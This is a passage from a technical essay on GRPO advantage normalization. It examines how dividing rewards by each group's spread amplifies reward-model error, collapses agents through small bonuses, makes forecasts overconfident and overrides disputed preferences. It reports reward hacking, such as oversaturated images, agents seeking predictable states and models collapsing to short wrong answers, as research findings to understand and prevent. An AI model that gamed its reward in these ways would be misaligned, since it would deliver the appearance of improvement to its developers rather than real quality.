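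Suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 on both the punctuation exercise (prompt A) and the meal plan (prompt B). The rewards on A have a standard deviation of 0.5, so true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.3, and error makes up 0.16/0.25 = 64 percent of the variance in rewards. On B, where the rewards have a standard deviation of 2.0, error makes up 4 percent.

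If each answer's error is fixed, the formula for the optimal policy gives the result of training on these rewards. The table assumes that everything is Gaussian and that the policy moves a total of one nat across the two prompts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gain, raw rewards | 0.06 | 2.63 | 2.70 |
| False gain, raw rewards | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| True gain, z-scores | 0.18 | 1.92 | 2.10 |
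| False gain, z-scores | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

With z-scores, 16 percent of the apparent improvement is false, compared with 7.5 percent with raw rewards, and the true gain is about a fifth smaller. The extra false gain comes from A, where most of the available apparent improvement is error.

This result depends on the errors being equally large on both prompts. If the reward model uses a smaller scale on A for both errors and quality, error makes up the same share of the variance on both prompts, and division doesn't amplify it relative to quality. If true quality varies equally on both prompts and B's extra spread is all error, division is safer, because raw rewards would move the policy sixteen times as far on B as on A, mostly in response to error. Li and colleagues conclude that division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered, which holds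 if prompts differ mainly in how much their answers vary in true quality.

Ranks have the same weakness. In this example, they apply equal pressure to prompts A and B, even though the higher-scoring of two answers is the worse one 30 percent of the time on A and 6 percent on B. Ranks do keep a single extreme score from dominating a group.

Adding a constant c to the divisor reduces the amplification. With c = 0.5, rewards on A are multiplied by 1/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1 and those on B by 1/(2.0 + 0.5) = 0.4, so the ratio between the multipliers drops from 4 to 2.5. Most implementations include a constant, but only to prevent division by zero. With a typical value of 10⁻⁶, a group whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.001 still gets 99.9 percent of the full amplification.

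Errors that change every time the model scores an answer average out over training, so they mainly make the updates noisier. Fixed errors, as in the table, waste some of the policy's movement, but true quality still rises. Quality falls only if the errors favour something that makes answers worse, such as padding. If they favour it on many prompts, a network that shares its parameters across prompts can learn it as a general behaviour.

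### Learned rewards with and without the division

Li and colleagues tested the effect while developing DARLING, a method that rewards answers for being both good and different from one another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts, with eight answers per prompt and an eight-billion-parameter reward model. Ordinary GRPO gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.74 percent on AlpacaEval 2, and removing only the division raised it to 52.57 percent. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, the win rate rose from 61.1 to 68.1 percent, although the uncertainty intervals overlap slightly.

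They repeated the comparison with two rewards that also measured diversity. Removing the division raised the AlpacaEval score by 5.3 points with the first reward and 3.5 with the second. The creative-writing score rose by 6.6 points with the first and fell by 0.9 with the second. Each figure comes from a single trained model. The comparisons also used the same training settings rather than the same KL, and removing the division changes the size of the rewards relative to the KL penalty. The results favour leaving out the division in this setting, but they don't show how much of the gain came from amplifying less error.

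On competition mathematics, the division made almost no difference. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 23.4 percent on the first attempt with division and 23.5 percent without it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of noise in rewards from an automatic checker. But with 0/1 rewards and small groups, the divisor varies little between prompts, so removing it would change little even if the checker made mistakes.

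*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the two explanations because its rewards are both noisy and binary. It trains models to recommend films, books and music, using Reddit requests that had drawn several replies. The standard method rewards a recommended title if it appears in one randomly chosen reply. On the film data, the choice of reply accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the advantages. Even so, dividing by each group's standard deviation gave better recommendations than dividing by the batch's in six of ten comparisons, and the gap never exceeded about 1.2 percentage points. Noise alone therefore doesn't make per-prompt division harmful, and the spread must also differ greatly between groups.

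In the same study, averaging the reward over all the replies removed the noise from choosing one, but it also created very small rewards. A title that one of 40 people named earns 1/40. If it is the only match in its group, division gives it the same advantage as a title that all 40 named. In one run with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the KL rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. With controls on the length of the lists, a two-billion-parameter Qwen model trained normally on the averaged reward, so the Llama run is a worst case rather than the usual result.

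Graded rewards from a language-model judge have the same weakness. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that centres these rewards without dividing them. In a diagnostic run with a seven-billion-parameter model, the reward rose faster and peaked higher without the division. This is a measure of the training reward, so it is evidence of faster optimization but not of less overoptimization.

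Division can bias training even when the scoring rule is exactly right. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes training GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to forecast events. One version used the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. On average, a forecaster gets the best Brier score by reporting the true probability. With division, forecasts became steadily worse and too extreme, while the model's ability to pick the most likely outcome hardly changed. Training on a logarithmic score had the same effect.

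For example, suppose an event has a 70 percent chance and all the forecasts in a group are close to 0.7. If the event happens, raising a forecast improves its Brier score at a rate of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If it doesn't, raising the forecast worsens the score at a rate of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. Over many such events the two effects cancel, because 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4, and this keeps the forecasts near 0.7. Division removes the difference in size, making the advantages equally large in both cases. The 70 percent of groups that push forecasts up then outweigh the 30 percent that push them down, and the forecasts drift towards certainty.

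### The "illusory advantage" in image generation

Reward hacking is easy to see in image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with GRPO and two reward models that score one image at a time. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

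Wang and colleagues attribute the overoptimization to an "illusory advantage". The reward models gave similar images nearly identical scores, and GRPO turned the tiny gaps into large advantages by dividing them by σ, the standard deviation of the group's scores. Their formula makes the gradient proportional to 1/σ, but this overstates the effect because the centred rewards shrink along with σ. A nearly tied group gets about as strong an update as any other group, which is still far too strong if its score differences are meaningless. HPSv2 had the smaller spread and failed sooner, which is consistent with this explanation, though two reward models can differ in many other ways.

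Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, has a judge compare every pair of images in a group and uses each image's win rate as its reward. The table shows scores on their own benchmark, which measures how well images match the prompt.

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 |
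| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 |

Converting the UnifiedReward scores into win rates greatly reduced the darkening, which supports the claim that amplified score gaps contributed to it. However, most of the improvement in the benchmark score came from using a better judge. The conversion added only 0.7 points, while switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.1.

Wang and colleagues also say that win rates increase the spread within each group. If the win rates come from scores without ties, eight images always get 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.33, however alike the images are. The spread can be more informative when a judge compares the images in pairs. If the judge cannot tell them apart and chooses at random, the standard deviation is typically only about 0.19. A developer could use this smaller spread to reduce the pressure on such prompts,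 but Pref-GRPO divides by it, which restores the full pressure.

Randomly reversing 10 percent of the judge's choices lowered the score only slightly, from 69.46 to 67.92. This doesn't test a judge that consistently prefers the wrong style. The extra comparisons increased the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight images per prompt, and from 5 to 22 seconds with sixteen.

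Independent quality measures did not reliably detect the hacking. Although the HPSv2-trained model produced oversaturated images, it scored higher than the starting model on all three automatic measures not used in training.

### Small bonuses on prompts where every answer fails

Nearly tied rewards also arise on hard prompts. With 0/1 rewards, a group of failures produces no update. But developers often add a small bonus or penalty, for example to discourage long answers, which gives the failures slightly different rewards. Division then turns these slight differences into full-sized advantages.

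If a group's failed attempts have rewards C + λs_i, where λ is the weight on the bonus, the z-scores are

λ(s_i − s̄)/(λσ_s) = (s_i − s̄)/σ_s.

The bonus's weight cancels, so reducing it doesn't reduce the pressure unless the bonus becomes comparable to the constant in the divisor or to another source of variation. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) derives this result and tests it on agents that perform household tasks in a text-based simulation. Success earned 10 points and failure none. At each step, the agent also predicted features of what it would see next and earned 0.1 times the change in its accuracy. These bonuses could total at most 0.1 points per attempt.

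All eleven runs that kept this bonus and the ordinary division collapsed, including those with 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. In the household simulation, the agents ended up predicting perfectly but never succeeding. Wang attributes this to a feedback loop in which agents seek predictable situations, succeed less often, and so produce more groups where only the bonus matters. Cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, and the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9. They could be that large because the software pooled up to 200 steps from four attempts when computing the mean and standard deviation.

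The main comparisons used the four-billion-parameter model, mostly with one run each.

| Prediction bonus | Treatment of the rewards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Centred and divided | 49.5% |
| Yes | Centred and divided | 1.0% |
| Yes | Centred only | 51.6% |
| No | Centred only | 52.6% |
| Yes | Divided, with all-fail groups removed | 39.6% |
| Random bonus | Centred and divided | 23.4% |

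Removing the division prevented the collapse, although the bonus still brought no benefit. Turning off the division after an agent had collapsed did not help it recover. The random bonus varied as much as the real one, but the agent could not influence it. It badly hurt performance, but the agent did not settle into complete failure. This fits the distinction between errors that add noise and errors that a policy can exploit.

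Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found a similar collapse in grade-school mathematics. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model received 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3. Every correct answer therefore scored at least 0.7 and every wrong one at most 0, but among wrong answers the shortest scored highest.

Yu gives the example of a failed group whose rewards range from −0.30 to −0.05. Dividing by their standard deviation, about 0.09, produces advantages of about ±1.4. Without the division, the advantages are about ±0.12, compared with ±0.7 in a group that contains both correct and wrong answers. Yu calls the enlarged values "phantom advantages" because they carry no information about correctness.

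The table shows accuracy after 40 steps, which started at about 71.5 percent. The figures with division are averages of four runs, while those without it come from one run each.

| Groups removed from training | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 71.8% |
| Groups with identical total rewards | 4.0% | 74.7% |
| Groups with all answers correct or all wrong | 75.4% | 73.8% |

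Filtering by total reward fails because wrong answers of different lengths have different totals, so a group of wrong answers appears to contain useful information. Yu confirmed this with the official DAPO training program, where changing only which measure the filter uses raised final accuracy from 16.0 to 76.3 percent. DAPO's published recipe uses the setting that avoids this failure.

A seven-billion-parameter model training on harder mathematics problems also collapsed to zero with division and no filter, but reached 67.5 percent without division. On the easier problems, the larger model began at 91.3 percent and had at most one all-fail group in each batch of 32, so the penalty had little opportunity to do harm. The type of shortcut matters too. Single runs that favoured long wrong answers, or wrong answers in the correct format, did not collapse within 40 steps. Such answers still leave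 room to solve the problem, which an answer of one or two tokens does not.

### Does overoptimization start at a different point on each prompt?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the classic study of how overoptimization grows as a policy moves away from its reference, in both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. Typically, the reward model's score keeps rising while a more trusted score peaks and then falls. These curves normally average over prompts, so the peak is not necessarily the best stopping point for any particular prompt.

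As an invented example, suppose that moving a distance d = √KL changes true quality by 2d − d² on one prompt and by 2d − d²/3 on another. Quality peaks at 1 nat on the first prompt and at 9 nats on the second. Average quality peaks at 2.25 nats, where quality is already falling on the first prompt and still rising on the second. Stopping both there gives a total gain of 3, while stopping each at its own peak gives 4, and the average curve hides this difference.

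Few studies appear to have measured overoptimization directly on individual prompts. Recent work on choosing N for each prompt focuses on efficiency instead. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) notes that some prompts yield a strong answer after a few samples while others need many, and uses this to save computation. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) likewise weighs reward against the time and computation needed to generate answers. It assumes that, for a given prompt, an answer with a higher reward is preferable, which rules out overoptimization and leaves saving time and computation as the only reason to stop sampling.

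Best-of-N would nevertheless suit a direct test, because it moves the policy about equally far on every prompt with many distinct answers. A developer could sort prompts by the spread of their rewards, pick the highest-reward answer out of 64 for each, and have people or a stronger judge assess the results. In the example with equal errors on A and B, the reward would rise by about 1.2 points on A but true quality by only 0.4. On B, the reward would rise by about 4.7 points and true quality by 4.5. If the share of the reward gain that reflected real improvement were similar at every spread, the case against dividing would be much weaker.

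The training studies provide only indirect evidence. Wang's and Yu's experiments link collapse to groups in which every attempt failed. This shows where the pressure comes from, but the experiments don't measure the true quality of each prompt's answers as the KL rises. Li and colleagues' chat experiments report average win rates at the end of training.

### Remedies and their costs

Removing the division is the simplest remedy, and it needs no extra samples or scores. However, each step is then no longer fitted to the prompt's curvature, and small differences that matter are weakened too. In the tool-calling experiment by Liu and colleagues, the correctness reward ended higher without the division, but the models never learned the correct format. With the division, they learned it through the same amplification that destroyed Yu's models.

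Removing the division also cannot fix a reward that favours the wrong behaviour on average. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a choice between an action that reliably earns an auxiliary reward, such as one for brevity, and another that sometimes earns the main reward for correctness. If each reward is worth one point and the two never occur together, a short wrong answer always earns 1, while an attempt that succeeds 90 percent of the time earns 0.9 on average. Training moves the model towards the short answer with or without the division. In Yu's experiment, by contrast, every correct answer outscored every wrong one, so the raw rewards already favoured correct answers.

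Giving the auxiliary reward only to correct answers removes this incentive. When the auxiliary reward was for brevity, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 58.1 percent of problems within four attempts under this rule, compared with 22.0 percent when the brevity and correctness rewards were added together. The rule requires a reliable measure of correctness, which most chat prompts lack.

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation also avoids the amplification, and it keeps the size of the rewards steady relative to the KL penalty. In the example with A and B, the common divisor is about 1.46, so error contributes 0.27 to the typical advantage on both prompts, compared with 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B when each prompt has its own divisor. However, a few prompts with very widely spread rewards can shrink the advantages on all the others in the batch.

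A developer can also leave out prompts whose rewards vary little. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted an agent's training prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured the gradients. The gradient from the rewards grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed the same. The KL and entropy terms can therefore dominate on low-variance prompts, even without the division. They link this to "template collapse", in which the agent's reasoning looks varied on any one prompt but hardly depends on the prompt.

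Their filter ranks prompts by variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total variance. If that share were 90 percent and the batch contained only A and B, the filter would keep B and drop A. Wang, Gui and colleagues report better performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and programming. But the filter discards answers the model has already generated, underuses prompts the model rarely solves, and keeps any prompt whose large spread is an error.

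Reliability weighting tries to identify the errors instead of inferring them from the spread. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, score each answer twice and reduce its influence when the training score is much higher than the second one. In their experiment on medical questions, the weight was

w = exp(−2 · max(0, D/0.1 − 1.645)),

where D is the training score minus the second score. An answer keeps its full weight up to a gap of about 0.16. At 0.2 the weight falls to 0.49, and at 0.3 to 0.07.

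Each answer's weight must be applied before the advantages are computed. Suppose seven answers score 0 and an eighth gets a high score by mistake. GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38 each. Reducing the eighth's advantage afterwards leaves the other seven with penalties they don't deserve. STAR-GRPO uses the weights to estimate the centre of the group, so an answer with a weight of 0.05 gets an advantage of at most 0.05 and lowers each of the others by at most 0.007. It also uses one scale for the whole batch and reduces the pressure on an entire prompt when most of its scores look doubtful.

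Tian and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against rubric-based scores from GPT-4o mini. A Gemini model supplied the second score, and a Claude model not used in training judged the results.

| | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Gap between the two | 0.294 | 0.232 |

The independent score rose while the training score fell, as expected if overoptimization had decreased. The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from the reliability weights, because STAR-GRPO also replaces each prompt's own divisor with a shared one and limits extreme advantages. STAR-GRPO requires a second score for every answer, and at times it excluded about 11 percent of the groups as too unreliable. It also can't detect errors that both scorers make, so if both give high scores to the same confident but mistaken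 medical advice, that answer keeps its full weight.

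## Prompts on which people disagree

STAR-GRPO treats a difference between two scorers as a sign that one of them is wrong. But human scorers may differ because they want different things. For example, on a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model answer is 356 words long and another is 53, and annotators disagree about which they prefer.

Disputed prompts are easy to confuse with mid-difficulty ones because both can produce evenly mixed rewards. If a policy solves an algebra problem half the time, everyone agrees which answers are right, so training can raise the success rate to 1. On a disputed prompt, the judges are split, and no answer can satisfy them all. Suppose each reward is the vote of one randomly chosen person, and half of all people approve of any given answer. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as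 on the algebra problem. A filter like Bae and colleagues', which keeps prompts with success rates between 0.3 and 0.7, would keep this prompt even though training can't raise its mean reward.

### A near-even split and a near-unanimous one

In theory, Bradley–Terry rewards distinguish prompts on which people disagree from those on which they agree. If 51 percent of people prefer one answer, its reward is log(0.51/0.49) = 0.04 points higher. If 99 percent prefer it, the gap is 4.6. Raw rewards therefore put little pressure on the disputed prompt and much more on the agreed one. Z-scores and ranks remove this difference. With two equally likely answers, the z-scores are +1 and −1 whatever the gap, and the quantile rewards always differ by one half.

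Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where GRPO settles on a question with two possible answers, a and b. For groups of two, the final probability of the better answer a is

π(a) = ½ · [ 1 − b + √( (1 − b)² + 4b · π_ref(a) ) ], where b = β/γ,

and γ is the share of comparisons that a wins minus the share it loses. With fixed scores, the higher-scoring answer wins every comparison, so γ is 1 for a gap of 0.04 and for a gap of 4.6. The table gives the probability of the preferred answer after training, if both answers start at 50 percent.

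| Reward | 51–49 split, β = 1 | 99–1 split, β = 1 | 51–49 split, β = 0.1 | 99–1 split, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 51% | 99% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| Fixed z-scores | 88% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Ranks | 62% | 62% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| GRPO, groups of two | 71% | 71% | 95% | 95% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 85% | 85% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| GRPO, groups of two, a fresh vote each time | 50.5% | 70% | 55% | 95% |

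In the last row, a randomly chosen person judges each pair, replacing the fixed score. The preferred answer now loses 49 percent of the comparisons on the disputed prompt, so γ is 0.02 there and 0.98 on the agreed prompt. Division preserves the strength of the preference here because that strength is measured by how often each answer wins. Division removes it only after a reward model has combined many votes into one score.

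Raw scores keep the model near an even split on the disputed prompt only while β is fairly large. At β = 0.01, even the 51–49 split ends with the model giving the majority's preferred response 98 percent of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse".

Real groups contain more than two kinds of answer, which delays the erasure under GRPO. Suppose four of eight answers score 0.04, three score 0, and one is incoherent and scores −4.6. The incoherent answer accounts for nearly all the spread, so dividing by the standard deviation leaves a difference of only 0.03 between the disputed answers. Once the policy stops producing incoherent answers, that difference grows to about 2. GRPO therefore trains strongly on the disputed difference late in training, when little else distinguishes the answers.

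### Three causes of a small gap

Disagreement among users is only one possible cause of a small reward gap, but the case for pushing gently on small gaps assumes that it is the cause. Suppose 51 percent of users would choose the long answer about necklaces 99 times in 100, and the other 49 percent would choose the short one just as reliably. Their pooled votes split 51–49, so the reward gap is 0.04. The gap would be the same if nobody cared and everyone chose almost at random, or if the reward model had been trained on too few similar examples to predict which answer people prefer.

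The right response depends on the cause. If users are indifferent, training on the prompt would achieve little, and the developer should leave it alone. If the reward model is unsure, the developer needs more labels, and applying only gentle pressure may miss an improvement that everyone would welcome. If users have opposite tastes, tailoring the answer to each user would help a great deal, because it would please 99 percent of them, while any single answer would please only about half.

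Comparisons alone can't separate these cases. A Gaussian reward model gives each answer a mean reward and a standard deviation, which could represent disagreement. But in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They address this by also asking how often an answer clears two fixed quality thresholds. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84 percent of an answer's ratings clear the lower one and 16 percent the upper, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.5. An answer with figures of 60 and 40 percent has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 2, so people disagree about it far more.

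Even a mean and a standard deviation can fail to show how people disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human ratings often form clusters or opposite camps instead of scattering around an average. Its reward model predicts a distribution of rewards, which has several peaks more often as human disagreement rises.

### How reward models score disputed pairs

Annotators often disagree in preference data. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, leaving out cases where all the preferences were slight. The researchers examined samples of these pairs and found that length contributed to about 40 percent of the disputes, and format and unclear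 prompts to many others. Errors in the answers contributed to 14 percent in one dataset and 24 percent in the other.

Standard reward models score two answers almost as far apart when annotators disagree about which is better as when they agree. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness ratings, scored the answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed. When some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others the opposite, the gap was still 1.34. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, it was 0.86. A small gap was therefore a better sign of indifference than of disagreement.

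Zhang and colleagues also tested whether small gaps could be used to identify strongly disputed pairs. When a strongly disputed pair was compared with another pair, the disputed one had the smaller gap only 40 to 49 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Training on every annotator's vote instead of the majority label didn't help. Reward models that predict a distribution of scores identified the disputed pair 55 to 65 percent of the time, which is still too unreliable for setting the pressure on individual prompts.

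Language-model judges were no better at identifying disputed pairs. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner for 74 percent of disputed pairs and 73 percent of agreed ones. A developer who switches from z-scores to raw rewards therefore shouldn't expect weaker training pressure on disputed prompts, because the raw reward gaps may be large.

There is some evidence that preserving disagreement in the labels helps. Fang and colleagues trained one Bradley–Terry model on the actual vote shares and another on majority labels. The vote-share model produced smaller gaps, as intended. The two models were about equally good at picking the best of several answers, but PPO training against the majority-label model soon lowered quality, while quality held up better with the vote-share model. Their own model, with the two thresholds, did best, and penalizing uncertain answers improved its choices further.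 However, its threshold labels came from stronger reward models and language-model judges, so it also learned from their judgments of quality. The final measure of quality was another reward model's score, which can't show whether people with minority tastes were better served.

### Overconfidence about random outcomes

When people disagree, a model can also estimate the split, for instance that 60 percent would prefer the shorter answer. A randomly chosen person's preference is then a random outcome, like the result of an experiment. Dividing by each prompt's spread makes forecasts of such outcomes badly overconfident.

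Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, rewarded each forecast with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On average, this score is highest for a forecaster who reports the true probability. They first used 10,000 simulated yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes". Next, they trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in human cells. The table shows calibration error, the average difference between the forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies.

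| Method | Simulated questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

In the simulation, GRPO ended up forecasting 99 percent for every category whose true rate was above one half and 1 percent for every category below it. Accuracy depends only on whether a forecast is above or below one half, so it barely differed between the methods, at about 75 percent in the simulation and 67 to 68 percent on the genes. A developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

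The cause is the one behind *AlphaBet*'s extreme forecasts. When the forecasts in a group are close together, division makes the upward push after a "yes" as strong as the downward push after a "no". If the true probability is p, the average push is therefore proportional to

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which doesn't depend on the forecast. It keeps pushing the forecast upward whenever p is above one half, so a 51 percent event ends at the same extreme as a 99 percent event and only takes longer to get there.

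The bias arises because every forecast in the group is scored against the same single outcome. If a developer has many votes on a prompt and scores each forecast against the actual vote share, division only rescales the push, and the best forecast is still the true probability. Bereket and Leskovec note that such reliable shares are often unavailable. When each question has only one outcome, removing the division is the simpler remedy.

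How developers test calibration also matters. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives the example of an item on which annotators split 60–40. A model that predicts the majority label with complete confidence has no calibration error if the test counts that label as the truth, yet it ignores 40 percent of the annotators. In the study, models trained with checker rewards predicted disagreement less well than models trained on human preferences. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) uses a reward that favours confident labels where annotators agree and discourages them where annotators disagree.

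### One majority answer or a spread of answers

Most users want an answer, not a forecast of opinion. If the model gives one answer and knows nothing about the user, the majority's choice pleases the most people. On a 60–40 question, always giving the majority answer suits 60 percent of users, while giving each answer as often as people prefer it suits 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent. This is the best argument for treating majority preference as enough. Judged by the share of users satisfied, the strong push from z-scores and ranks does no harm on disputed prompts, provided the reward model has identified the majority correctly.

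The argument is weaker if users can ask again. With two attempts, matching the split gives 76 percent of users at least one answer they prefer, while repeating the majority answer still suits 60 percent. Counting how many users prefer each answer also ignores how much each person cares. If the 40 percent who like short answers are the same people on every prompt, the majority answer never suits them.

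Matching the split requires a different objective, because an ordinary reward is highest when the policy always gives the best-scoring answer. One option is to replace the KL penalty with a bonus for the policy's entropy. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the optimal policy is proportional to exp(r), so it chooses between two answers with exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities, regardless of the reference policy. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* argues for this aim, which it calls "preference matching".

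Another option is to reward answers that are popular but not overused within the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. The model answers as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. If t(y) is the share of people there who gave answer y, the reward is

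r(y) = 2t(y) − (share of the other answers in the group that are also y).

The reward's average is Σt² − Σ(π − t)², which is highest when the policy's probabilities π match the survey shares t. But GRPO doesn't train the policy towards that match. In a group of two, both answers receive the same penalty if they agree and none if they differ, so subtracting the group mean always cancels the penalty. This leaves t(y₁) − t(y₂), which favours the more popular answer however often the policy already gives it.

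Subtracting a baseline from an answer's reward leaves the average update unchanged only if the baseline doesn't depend on that answer. Here, the baseline is the mean reward, and each answer changes it by changing the rewards of the others. Gao and colleagues describe the result as a tournament, because an answer gains by lowering the rewards of the rest of its group.

Their correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with its effect on the group's total reward. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, without a KL penalty, and tested it on 510 new questions. The table's third column shows the result of applying their formulas to a question with a 60–40 split. The error is the squared distance between the model's answers and the survey.

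| Method | Answers per group | Predicted split on a 60–40 question | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.197 |
| GRPO | 2 | 100–0 | 0.491 |
| GRPO | 4 | 80–20 | 0.181 |
| GRPO | 8 | 73–27 | 0.179 |
| No group baseline | 2 | 70–30 | 0.131 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 60–40 | 0.081 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 60–40 | 0.077 |

GRPO in this table centres the rewards but doesn't divide them by their standard deviation. Adding that division gave an error of 0.508 with two answers per group and 0.207 with four, so the division isn't the cause here. Bereket and Leskovec's models also ended near the majority view, but removing the division fixes the problem only in their case. For this reward, a developer using groups of four could also fix GRPO by tripling the weight on the penalty, but no weight works for groups of two.

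Training a model to give more varied answers can lower the quality of each one. Gao and colleagues also trained the model on open-ended requests with a reward that combined quality and variety, again with groups of two. Ten answers from the GRPO model contained 2.7 distinct ones on average, compared with 4.6 from the Team-GRPO model. But a single answer scored 9.0 for quality with GRPO and 8.5 with Team-GRPO. The survey experiment also had a known target distribution, which few chat prompts have.

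### Tailoring answers to the user

If the model has information about a user's preferences, a disputed prompt can become an easy one. In the necklace example, the reward gap is 0.04 across all users, but 4.6 among those who like long answers and 4.6 in the opposite direction among those who like short ones. Pressure can then be strong without overriding anyone's preference.

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that GRPO's normalization favours majority tastes. Their method, P-GRPO, clusters users with similar preferences, then normalizes each reward using the mean and standard deviation of all past rewards in the user's cluster.

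Their explanation is doubtful. By their own description, GRPO already compares answers written for the same user, so the group mean doesn't mix rewards from different users. Replacing that mean with the cluster's average should hardly change the average update. The change to the divisor matters more. GRPO divides by each prompt's own spread, while P-GRPO uses one divisor for all the prompts in a cluster. P-GRPO therefore preserves differences in preference strength between a user's prompts and removes differences in scale between clusters.

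They tested this with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model that predicted which film a user would watch next.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Normalizing by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Inferring each user's hidden preferences | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO was the only method with a statistically significant gain over GRPO. The gain disappeared when the researchers assigned users to clusters at random, so the original clusters were informative. But P-GRPO narrowed the gap between clusters by only about one point, which is weak evidence that GRPO suppressed minority tastes in particular.

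*From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates general quality from personal taste. One user's ideal day in Tokyo may centre on museums and another's on anime, but both need a route that works. The method z-scores quality rewards within each group, as GRPO does, but divides each user's taste rewards by a running estimate of their spread for that user. This keeps strict or generous users from having more influence than others, and avoids automatically enlarging a small difference in taste on one prompt. The full system also adds a new reward model and a memory of useful skills, so its overall gains don't show how much this scaling helps.

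Tailoring answers to users requires information about them. Wang, Peters and colleagues warn that tailoring can reinforce people's existing views and help bad actors target misinformation. They suggest that factual and safety-critical answers may need to be the same for everyone.

When people disagree over whether a model should refuse a request, the developer has to choose a rule and train firmly towards it, even if annotators are almost evenly split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts in WildBench, a chat benchmark, that their model rated most divisive, and found that 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing. Matching a 60–40 split on such a prompt would mean helping with a possibly dangerous request in some conversations and refusing it in others. Tailoring the response to each user would let the person asking decide whether the model complies. Gentle pressure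 would leave the reference policy's behaviour in place. Rewards from WildBench's own judge would train the model to comply without the developer having chosen that rule, since the judge preferred the complying answer every time.

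## What uneven pressure costs in capability and variety

Training on one prompt can change the model's answers to others, because all prompts share the same network. The formula for the optimal policy leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt separately. With 0/1 rewards, it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every prompt, so no success rate falls and pass@k rises for every k. If training lowers the model's success rate on some problems, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as the shared network or the small samples used in training.

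### How training on one prompt affects another

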